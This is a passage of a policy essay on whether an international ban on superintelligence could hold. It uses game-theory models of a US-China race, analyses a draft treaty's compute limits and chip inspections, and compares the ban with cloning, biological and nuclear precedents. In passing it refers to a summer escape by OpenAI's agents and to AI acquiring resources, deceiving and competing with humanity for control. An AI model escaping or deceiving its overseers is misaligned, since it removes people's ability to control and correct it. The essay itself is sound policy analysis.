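Recent versions of the argument usually name the rival. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, objected to the Statement on Superintelligence that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* quotes this objection and gives the institute's example, the Chinese company Alibaba, which has a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion to invest. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) collects similar statements to argue against them. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner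 predicts that countries that have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended acquiring human-level AI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Companies are under similar pressure, which may be why OpenAI wants its rivals to match its promise about human control.

Even if Washington and Beijing both thought superintelligence would probably be a disaster, each would have a reason to build slightly more capable systems than the other. Systems just short of superintelligence would still be extremely useful to an army or a drug company, and nobody knows exactly where the danger begins. A government that stopped early would lose influence to one that didn't, including influence over how the most dangerous systems are built.

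Vinge's reasoning works well against a ban in one country. It is weaker against a ban that all the leading countries adopt, because somebody would then have to cheat to build a superintelligent machine first. He also says that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. If so, the country that builds one first may gain no advantage from it, which would weaken his argument.

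### Competition as a law of life

Vinge attributed the outcome partly to people's "natural competitiveness". Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable comes close to a broader claim, that competition is a law of life which no authority can suspend.

The human body shows that living things can restrain competition among their parts, though not perfectly. Any cell could leave more copies of itself by dividing faster, but the body's controls stop nearly all of them from doing so. Winning a competition also doesn't always bring a lasting gain. When the controls fail, a tumour outcompetes the healthy tissue around it and then dies with the patient.

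No world government controls states the way a body controls its cells, so nobody can force the United States and China to keep a ban. Each would keep it only if it expected to do better that way than by breaking it, which depends on what it thinks it could gain by racing to build superintelligence.

### A game for two countries

In a simple model, two equally capable countries, A and B, must each decide whether to keep a ban or race to build a superintelligence. A country scores 100 if it gets a controllable superintelligence first, and 0 if it keeps the ban while its rival wins. If both keep the ban, each scores 60, because it stays independent and still has ordinary AI. If both race, each has an expected score of 40, which is 50 for an even chance of winning minus the 10 it spends on the race.

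| No risk of losing control | B keeps the ban | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the ban | 60, 60 | 0, 100 |
| A races | 100, 0 | 40, 40 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. It scores 100 instead of 60 if B keeps the ban, and 40 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true of B, so both race and score 40. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It is the strongest form of the feasibility objection, because the ban fails even though both countries would score 60 by keeping it.

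Now let *p* be the chance that the winner loses control of its system, and give that outcome a score of −100 for both countries. A country that races alone can then expect

100(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 100 − 200*p*

This is no more than 60 once *p* reaches 20%. From that point, neither country gains by breaking a ban that the other is keeping. At a risk of 30%, the scores are as follows.

| 30% risk of losing control | B keeps the ban | B races |
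|---|---|---|
| A keeps the ban | 60, 60 | −30, 40 |
| A races | 40, −30 | −5, −5 |

The worse the disaster, the lower the risk of losing control needed to make a ban worth keeping. If losing control scores −*L*, the threshold is 40 ÷ (100 + *L*), which is 10% for a score of −300 and 5% for −700. Someone who thinks human extinction is far worse than defeat by a rival should therefore want a ban to hold even if the risk is fairly low.

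But the second table has two stable outcomes. If A expects B to race, A still does better by racing, because −5 is better than −30. This is a trust dilemma, in which each country wants to keep the ban only if it is confident enough that the other will. At a 30% risk, A should keep the ban if it thinks B is at least 56% likely to do so. That threshold rises to 88% at a 22% risk and falls to 20% at a 50% risk.

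In this game, a country certain that its rival will race should race too unless the risk of disaster is above 80%. This threshold stays the same however bad the disaster would be, because the rival's system would be just as likely to cause it whether or not anyone else raced. Fear of superintelligence can therefore sustain an existing agreement even when it isn't enough to create one.

The chance of discovery also matters. If B notices A's secret project early enough to restart its own, A is in an ordinary race and scores 40 instead of 100. Even with no risk of losing control, A does better by keeping the ban if B is more than two-thirds likely to notice in time. With a 10% risk, which is too low to deter A by itself, it is enough for B to have about a 36% chance of noticing. The scores are invented, but they show that better inspection can partly make up for less fear of losing control,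 and vice versa.

### A model in which states choose to pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models a pause differently, as continuing to develop superintelligence with the greatest possible care. A state that pauses is certain to keep control if it still wins, while a state that races is faster but has a 15% chance of losing control if it wins. The researchers chose 15% after looking at surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

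Four other quantities affect the choice. The first is how far ahead the leading state is. The second is the winner's advantage, *W*, which is 0 if the loser does as well as the winner and 1 if the winner takes everything. The third is the harm from losing control, *C*, measured on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. The fourth is uncertainty, *σ*. When it is low, even a small lead nearly guarantees victory.

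Take equal rivals with *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning, worth 0.5. A state that races against a pausing rival raises its chance to about 82%, but 15% of those victories are disasters. It has no reason to break the pause if

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*) ≤ 0.5

which requires *C* to be at least about 1.6. Losing control must then be at least 1.6 times as far below a safe defeat as a safe defeat is below victory. Extinction would surely meet that condition for most people. Pausing while the rival races requires a much higher *C*. The table gives both thresholds for equal rivals, calculated from the paper's formulas.

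| | *C* at which a joint pause is stable | *C* at which a state pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| *W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Below the first threshold, both states race, which the paper calls Preemption. Between the two thresholds, they face the trust dilemma again. Above the second, both pause whatever they expect of each other, which the paper calls Safe Harmony. A smaller prize for the winner or more uncertainty makes a pause easier to sustain.

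A fourth possibility, Subversion, arises when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both took equal care, and *C* is 2. The leader pauses, because it will probably win anyway and has a lot to lose from an accident. The other state races, because it has no other realistic hope of winning.

The model refutes the claim that self-interested states must always race. It is less informative about a ban, because one of the two states always gets a superintelligence eventually. The model therefore fits a ban that lasts only until somebody has solved alignment. A permanent ban would rule out even a safe victory, so states would keep it only if they preferred a world without superintelligence. The paper describes *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in its equations the two states' chances of winning always add up to 100%, so *σ* measures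 uncertainty about who will win.

The 15% risk matters even more, because a government that put it at 1%, while expecting the same gain in speed from racing, would keep to a joint pause only if *C* was at least 38. The researchers argue that states are coming to see the cost as higher, citing the open letters of 2023, the AI safety summits and opinion polls. The polls used different questions in different years, so they can't establish a trend. Some of the political evidence is also out of date, since President Trump revoked the Biden administration's AI safety order in January 2025.

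The paper lists several other simplifications: the two states choose only once, the race ends as soon as one of them wins, and each government acts as a single person would. It suggests that more players would probably make a moratorium harder to sustain. It also notes that an American president faces an election every four years, which can make a short-term gain more attractive than a long-term national interest. A Chinese government considering a treaty would have to ask whether the next president would keep it.

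### Whether winning would be worth it

Katzke and Futerman argue that the two assumptions that make a race to superintelligence seem necessary also make it extremely dangerous. They accept both for the sake of argument. The first is that whichever state builds a superintelligence first gains a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are well-informed, rational actors that care most about their own survival.

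A race to build superintelligence would be dangerous even before anyone won it. Nuclear powers leave one another alone largely because each could retaliate after an attack. If an American superintelligence could remove China's ability to retaliate, China would have reason to attack American data centres with hackers or conventional missiles before the project was finished. The United States could avoid an attack only in three cases. China might not understand what was coming, but then the United States would have no rival to race against. The project might stay secret, but that is unlikely when it needs enormous data centres. Or China might think it could win the race itself, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety. If Chinese spies could steal the system, an attack would be less likely, but the American lead would disappear.

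The next danger is losing control of the system. A machine that could defeat the armed forces of a great power could also defeat those of the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage probably requires a very sudden jump in ability, since rivals could keep pace with gradual progress. A sudden jump would also leave the least time to develop methods of control.

Even a country that kept control of its superintelligent system might lose what it was trying to protect. The few officials or executives who commanded the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners. An American project meant to protect democracy from China could make a coup at home much easier.

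Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their illustrative scores, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these scores, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that the other will. But giving a lone racer only 2 already assumes that victory is worth very little, so the scores don't support the conclusion.

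In a more useful example of theirs, the United States is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about national survival will go ahead, accepting a 10% risk to humanity to avoid a 20% risk to itself. But if an agreement could reduce the chance of a Chinese project to 5%, the same selfish government would do better to hold back.

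Both conclusions depend on what governments expect to gain from superintelligence. A government that expected faster growth and better weapons, but no decisive victory, could still want to lead and would have less reason to fear an attack. Katzke and Futerman's argument doesn't address that kind of race. They also expect superintelligence projects to be easy to distinguish from ordinary commercial AI, which would make a narrow treaty easier to verify without exposing military secrets. That looked more plausible in 2024 than it does in 2026, when the companies closest to superintelligence are developing it through the same general-purpose models they sell commercially.

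### Companies, and governments that disagree about the risk

Neither paper treats companies as separate decision-makers. A company can't lose more than it owns, so if its directors consider only the company's interests, even a global catastrophe is little worse than bankruptcy. In the game above, setting *L* to 0 raises the threshold for restraint from 20% to 40%. At a 30% risk, two governments would therefore have reason to keep a ban, while companies in the same position would still have reason to race.

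Companies, unlike states, have a government above them. The British draft's life sentences and fines of 10% of turnover would make racing a bad choice for a company that expected to be caught. A law can also protect a cautious company from losing customers to a reckless one, which a voluntary promise can't do. A company could still move abroad, as Yudkowsky planned to do in 1999, so a domestic ban depends on an agreement among governments.

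Such an agreement could fail because governments disagree about the danger, even if neither is greedy. Suppose the American government puts the risk of losing control at 5% and the Chinese government puts it at 50%. On the original scores, the Americans expect 90 from racing alone and 60 from a ban, so they race. Once the Chinese know this, they expect to do better by racing too, because staying out would be better only if they put the risk above 80%. The average of the two estimates is 27.5%, but a stable ban requires each government to put the risk above 20%, so the Americans would have to raise their estimate.

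### The American and Chinese positions in late 2026

American policy documents treat leadership in AI as a goal that regulation would endanger. The Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an executive order from that December, presents AI leadership as a way to promote American security and "dominance across many domains". The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order from June, attributes the country's lead partly to its refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

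The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which Trump signed on 29 September, mainly carries out the change of name from "AI" to "Super Intelligence" that he had announced at the United Nations a week earlier, although it sounds like a decision to build superintelligence. According to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, the order exempts statutes and older documents and gives the new term the same meaning as the old one. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* reports that Trump's science adviser had 60 days to propose a legal definition, and that the White House has already used the term for America.gov, a website that answers questions about public services.

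Trump has been more explicit in speech. He told reporters after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wants to stop American progress because it is behind (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He put the American lead at a year or more. On 19 November, at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen, he called the technology "almost completely good" and said he would not allow "any form of globalist regulation" to control or stifle it (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)).

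Trump treats the American lead as a reason not to slow down. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a lead makes the leader more willing to slow down, because a careful leader will probably still win. A ban, however, would require the leader to give up a victory it expects. If A had an 80% chance of winning the game above and no risk of losing control, an open race would be worth 70 to it and a ban only 60, so A would have no reason to sign. If that risk were 10%, the race would be worth only 52, so even a confident leader would prefer a ban that both sides kept.

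Chinese documents describe the danger more openly. In its 2025 safety framework, China's cyberspace regulator warned that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, acquire resources by itself and "pose risks of competing with humanity for control". Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) quotes the passage and reports that the 2026 update describes AI as increasingly able to deceive. Xi said in July that AI should always be under human control and called for more laws, monitoring and emergency response systems, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*.

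China isn't slowing down either. Mint reports that the state security minister, Chen Yixin, called AI the "core engine of a new round of technological revolution" and the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States. He listed threats to Communist Party rule among its dangers. Some engineers at Chinese laboratories believe they are months or more behind and consider an existential threat remote. In a July speech, Xi Jinping objected to countries putting their own security above that of others, apparently referring to American limits on chip exports.

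Before meeting Xi in September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have ‘responsibility to ensure AI development’*). He may be partly right about China's motives, because limits on the most advanced systems would disadvantage the leading country more than the one behind it. Xi's public requests for stronger safeguards don't fit Trump's description, but Xi hasn't proposed to stop building more capable systems.

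The US and China have agreed on a few modest steps. In September they set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). After they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both leaders wanted people involved in any military decision made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that Xi had urged Trump to work with China to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

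If each government used an incident channel to tell the other about escapes like the one by OpenAI's agents in the summer, both would be judging the risk from the same evidence. The channel wouldn't limit what either country may build, but it might bring their estimates of the risk closer together. A ban could hold only if neither thought the risk was low enough to make racing worthwhile.

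## Could a ban be enforced, and for how long?

Governments that agreed about the danger would still need a way to catch one another cheating. The most detailed plan for this is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which four researchers at Yudkowsky's institute published in November 2025. It contains fifteen draft treaty articles with a commentary. The plan depends on the fact that, with present methods, training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and hard to hide.

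### What the draft treaty forbids

The draft defines a superintelligence as an AI so far beyond human ability that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test a system for that, so the working rules instead limit the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build a superintelligence.

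| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | Free, with no duty to report |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Legal with advance approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ | Forbidden, apart from approved exceptions |
| More than 10²³, for further training of a model older than the treaty | Forbidden, apart from approved exceptions |

The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold that would trigger the pause in Sanders and Casar's bill, and some developers had already passed it by 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model. The drafters chose a low figure because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and because they expected methods to improve before any treaty took effect. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. Exceptions could cover uses such as medical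 technology and self-driving cars.

For a run in the middle band, the developer would hand over its code and data in advance and use only techniques on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to approve the run in writing. The United States and China would also be the first members of the treaty's Executive Council, each with a veto.

### Finding the chips

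The draft requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI processors to be in a declared facility. That many cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists own them. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

Under the drafters' timetable, governments would locate every cluster of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. The largest are easy to find. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, not counting cooling, and satellites can detect the power lines and the waste heat. Inspectors might also visit aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of power, to check that nobody has turned one into a data centre. To find smaller clusters, police would rely on sales records, interviews with technicians and sting operations, and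 governments could pay owners to hand in their chips.

The drafters admit that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite hard to find. Their timetable allows two years for these clusters, but the treaty text gives states only 120 days to register everything. They also think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 of these chips, gathered in one place, could reach the forbidden 10²⁴ operations in less than three hours.

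New chips are easier to track. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore track most new chips from the production line to the data centre, though they would also have to cover China's growing chip industry.

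Once the chips are in a declared building, inspectors have to make sure nobody is training a new model on them. Kaplan objected that a data centre might just as well be streaming films, but this is a stronger objection to satellite monitoring than to inspections inside the building. With 2025 methods, training requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model does, so slow network cables would prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. Inspectors could also rerun samples of the declared work to see whether the results match. If they couldn't verify what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off. The drafters don't trust the security features in current chips enough to rely on them for remote monitoring, and expect better ones to take two to five years to develop.

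Members could also request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, with access within 24 hours and a limit of 20 inspections a year in each country. But the Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the drafters' model for this procedure, has a better rule, which lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. A veto would look suspicious, and each country would still have its spies and satellites. But suspicion alone might restart the race, even without proof that anyone had cheated.

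### Violators, outsiders and states that leave

A member that broke the rules could face sanctions, closer monitoring or the loss of its AI hardware. Members wouldn't sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to states that didn't join. If there was credible evidence that any country was building a superintelligence or was about to start, members could take "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging its computers, seizing its chips and bombing its data centres. Except in emergencies, force would be a last resort. A state that used it would have to announce its purpose and the conditions for stopping, and couldn't annex territory or use the attack to change a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

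The drafters cite as precedents the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. Bombing a data centre in China or the United States would be far more dangerous, and the country attacked might well break its promise not to retaliate. The threat of force is therefore credible mainly against weaker states. Fear of a renewed race would have to restrain the two leading powers.

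A member could leave the agreement after giving 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. It could still be attacked if it then tried to build a superintelligence. The drafters acknowledge that such rules may not restrain a determined state. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a bomb in 2006 and kept its programme despite sanctions. As one stronger option, the drafters mention kill switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips.

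The treaty has no expiry date, although its drafters intend the ban to end. They suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have a track record of several years of success, experts agree that the methods would work on a superintelligence, and there are strong controls on misuse. A cautious, internationally monitored project could then build one. The treaty's article on duration includes none of these conditions, and any amendment would need the consent of both the United States and China. Either country could therefore make the ban permanent by refusing to agree that the conditions had been met.

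### How better methods weaken a fixed limit

A limit on operations restrains ability only while methods stay the same. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explains how improvements in methods are usually measured. If a new method reaches the same ability with a third of the operations, its compute efficiency gain is 3. Multiplying the operations used by this gain gives the "effective compute", the number of operations the old method would have needed.

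The treaty's drafters cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given ability fall by a factor of three each year. After *n* years, a legal run of 10²⁴ operations would then have an effective compute of

10²⁴ × 3ⁿ

Over five years, the gain is 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243.

| Years after the limit takes effect | Effective compute of a run at the limit | Operations needed to match the original limit |
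|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 × 10²¹ |

After five years, an approved run could therefore produce a model that would have taken about 80 times as much computing as DeepSeek's V3 with the original methods. The last column is more worrying, because 4.1 × 10²¹ operations is below the level at which anyone has to report a run. Sixteen undeclared H100s could produce in three days a model that the treaty had originally barred everyone from training.

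The treaty's technical body could lower the limits, but it would also have to reduce the size of the clusters that people may keep without monitoring. If that allowance were cut to a third each year, it would fall from 16 chips to less than one within three years. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which the drafters consider wrong and perhaps impossible.

Progress can also come in jumps. The drafters cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A smaller example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100s (METR, 2026). The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the time has fallen from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, a 33-fold gain from 82 improvements.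 A factor of three a year would have given only about a 16-fold gain by December 2026. But some improvements make better use of the chips without reducing the number of operations, and tricks that work on a tiny model may not help a large one.

### Seven times faster

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, records the company's progress in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. It is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. A fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical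 probability given to the correct piece rose from 37% to 47%.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fits two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the first rate and less than eight months at the second.

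This doesn't show that the number of operations needed for a given ability is now falling seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a company spends more computing power on the same method. A compute limit would prevent that extra spending. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term investment in research and computing and a smaller part to automation, though it says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

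The LessWrong user gw thinks OpenAI was catching up, having failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applied two years' worth of research and spare computing power at once (*gw's Shortform*, 2026). The average supports caution about the steeper line, since a fall from 0.99 to 0.76 over roughly four years is only about 0.06 a year. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the graph's shape is partly an artefact of measurement, though Zvi doubts this. The figures also come from a single company and measure how well its models predict its own code.

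Even if the catching-up explanation is right, research could accumulate for two years and then take effect within months, so a regulator who revises a fixed limit once a year may act too late. Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. The draft treaty lets the head of its technical body change the limits immediately for 30 days in an emergency, but the Executive Council must approve keeping the change.

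Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits based on perplexity (the exponential of the loss) and other measurements, and not go past each limit until they have reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Developers could use better pretraining methods to get round a limit on operations, but not these limits, because they measure the result. Comparing companies' models would be difficult, however, because companies use different test data and divide text into pieces differently. Microsoft could compare its model directly with OpenAI's only because it had the same test data and divided text the same way.

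A limit on loss would also miss much of what makes a model capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on capability and GPT-4o scored 127, largely because of reinforcement learning after pretraining. Zvi notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years in which OpenAI's models improved greatly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability, and attributed it to models trained to reason step by step.

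Anthropic has warned that limiting only pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and to use the time to look for better methods. The draft treaty avoids the first of these effects because its limits count reinforcement learning too. It has no comparable limit on ways of getting more out of a finished model, such as better prompts, but its technical body would watch for those and could tighten the rules in response.

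### Banning the research as well

The main reason to ban some research is that AI could keep growing more capable through better methods even if a treaty restricted computing power. The draft therefore prohibits or controls research that would greatly improve general-purpose AI or make it much cheaper to train. It also covers research on spreading training over many small sites and on more efficient AI chips, because both would make a secret project easier to hide. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

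Yudkowsky and Soares accept, in *Why a research ban?* on their book's website, that no law can stop people from thinking about better algorithms in private. They guess that a ban on publishing them would deter 99.9% of people and nearly all companies, leaving the rest to the police and intelligence agencies. The treaty's drafters estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the main conferences. If the guess is right, only about 70 of the attendees would carry on. But they might be the most determined, and the guess doesn't cover researchers whose own government has hired them to break the ban.

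A ban could be useful even if it didn't stop all research. Suppose it slowed the improvement in methods from a factor of 3 a year to 1.3. Work that once took 10²⁴ operations would then drop below the reporting level of 10²² in about seventeen and a half years, rather than a little over four. The 1.3 figure is invented, but the example shows how an incomplete research ban could keep a compute limit useful for much longer.

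To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. The drafters concede that a few people working on a new approach to AI with ordinary computers could escape notice. If that approach needed far less computing power than current methods, the limits on chips would offer little protection.

The drafters also say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and the American precedents are mixed. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret as soon as anyone produces it, even a private citizen. The courts have never settled whether this violates freedom of speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. Until 1996, American export rules treated strong encryption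 as a weapon, but encryption software still spread around the world. A better method for training AI is more like encryption than a hydrogen bomb because it can spread as a file and needs no rare materials, though using it at scale may still take many chips.

General and applied research are also hard to separate. The researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 tested it mainly on translating between languages, which would have looked like a harmless application. Similarly, safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback to make models do what people want, and it also made chatbots much more useful. A ban that stopped such work could delay the progress in alignment that its drafters require before lifting it. Officials could approve these projects one at a time, but they would then have to judge in advance which ideas were dangerous.

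The most serious practical problem, AI research done by AI itself, has grown since the drafters wrote the treaty. They let people keep using existing models because, in August 2025, those models didn't seem able to do much to advance superintelligence by themselves. That is no longer a safe assumption, because *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi, reports that METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI's own research. Interviewing researchers won't reveal what a thousand AI agents are doing on legally declared chips. The drafters foresaw this, writing that once a model can do much of the work of AI research, a treaty must control how people use it as well as how they train new ones. They expected those controls to be more intrusive, and a treaty signed now would probably need them.

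### Cloning, germs and bombs

Human reproductive cloning looks like the most successful precedent. A 1998 European protocol forbids it, and many countries have their own laws, including a 2001 British law with a penalty of up to ten years in prison. The UN's declaration is not binding, and no international inspectors check for clones. Even so, nobody is known to have cloned a person. The company Clonaid announced a cloned baby in 2002 but never supplied evidence. The nearest thing to a violation came from the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who edited the genes of embryos that became twin girls. A Chinese court sent him to prison in 2019.

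The history of human cloning is a poor guide to whether a ban on superintelligence would hold. Scientists have held back from cloning people, but they had little to gain from it, whereas companies are spending billions to build superintelligence. A cloned child gives a government no power over its rivals, and cloning usually fails. When Chinese researchers cloned monkeys in 2018, they implanted 79 embryos to get two live animals.

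Biological weapons tempted governments more. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling them, but it has no inspectorate, and its members rely largely on voluntary declarations and conferences every five years. The Soviet Union helped found the treaty and then broke it with a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. An anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people in 1979, and the authorities blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the programme's true scale only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989.

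The Soviet government cheated even though germs are hard to aim and it already had thousands of nuclear weapons. A superintelligence that might bring lasting military dominance would be a stronger temptation, at least to a government that expected to control it. The episode also counts against relying on whistleblowers, since so many people kept the secret for so long. The limits on chips would be easier to check, because a large data centre is much easier to see than a laboratory. But inspectors enforcing the research ban would face much the same difficulty as anyone looking for a hidden germ programme.

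Nuclear weapons are the closest match to superintelligent systems, because both give a state power over its rivals and require rare equipment. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has 191 parties. It lets five states keep their bombs and forbids the others to acquire any. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, have nuclear weapons, and so does North Korea, which left it. Iraq and Iran hid nuclear work from inspectors while they were parties to the treaty.

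Most people consider the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty a success because many more states could have built a bomb than did. A superintelligence ban that worked equally well would be a failure by its drafters' standard, because they think a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everybody. The ban would also have to bind the strongest states, which the nuclear treaty exempts. It would be harder to enforce over time because the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability falls by a factor of three every year, while the uranium needed for a bomb does not. On the other hand, a government that expected to lose control of a superintelligence would have less reason to cheat than one building a bomb, since countries usually keep control of their bombs.

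A ban could be worth having even if it didn't last forever. If there were a 2% chance each year that somebody would build a superintelligence despite the ban, it would have an 82% chance of lasting ten years and a 55% chance of lasting thirty. At 5% a year, the chances would be 60% and 21%. Yudkowsky thought in 2023 that making a superintelligence safe might take at least about thirty years. Both the yearly risk and the fear of it would probably rise as methods improved. The drafters expect that leaders may have to weigh the danger of a secret project elsewhere against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building a superintelligence themselves.

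## What would a ban cost, and what could be done instead?

A ban would have drawbacks even if nobody broke it for thirty years. If a superintelligence could cure most diseases, people it could have saved would die in those years. Governments would also need more power over computers and researchers than they have now, and they might not give it back.

### The price of a year's delay

About 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.76% of humanity. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs these deaths against the danger of building superintelligence. Research would probably reduce that danger gradually, so each extra year of waiting has to reduce it enough to outweigh that year's deaths.

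Suppose that a superintelligence would stop people now alive from dying, unless it caused a catastrophe that killed everyone. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if somebody launches it today, *q* the chance if they wait a year, and *d* the 0.76% who die in the meantime. Launching today saves an expected share 1 − *p* of people, and waiting saves (1 − *d*)(1 − *q*). Waiting therefore saves more people if

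*p* − *q* > *d*(1 − *q*)

If *p* is 20%, the year must cut the chance of catastrophe by about 0.6 percentage points, to 19.4%. The table shows the required reduction for other starting risks.

| Chance of catastrophe today | Cut that justifies a year's wait | Share of the danger removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.76 points | 76% |
| 5% | 0.73 points | 15% |
| 20% | 0.61 points | 3% |
| 50% | 0.38 points | 0.8% |
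| 90% | 0.08 points | 0.09% |

Someone who puts the danger at 1% should wait a year only if research during that year can remove three-quarters of the danger. For someone who puts it at 50%, removing less than a hundredth of the danger is enough to justify the wait.

### Bostrom's case for launching early

Bostrom counts years of life instead of lives. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left. With a superintelligence's medicine, he supposes, everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 more years. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, and *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more years on average when

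(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. Bostrom concludes that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like Russian roulette.

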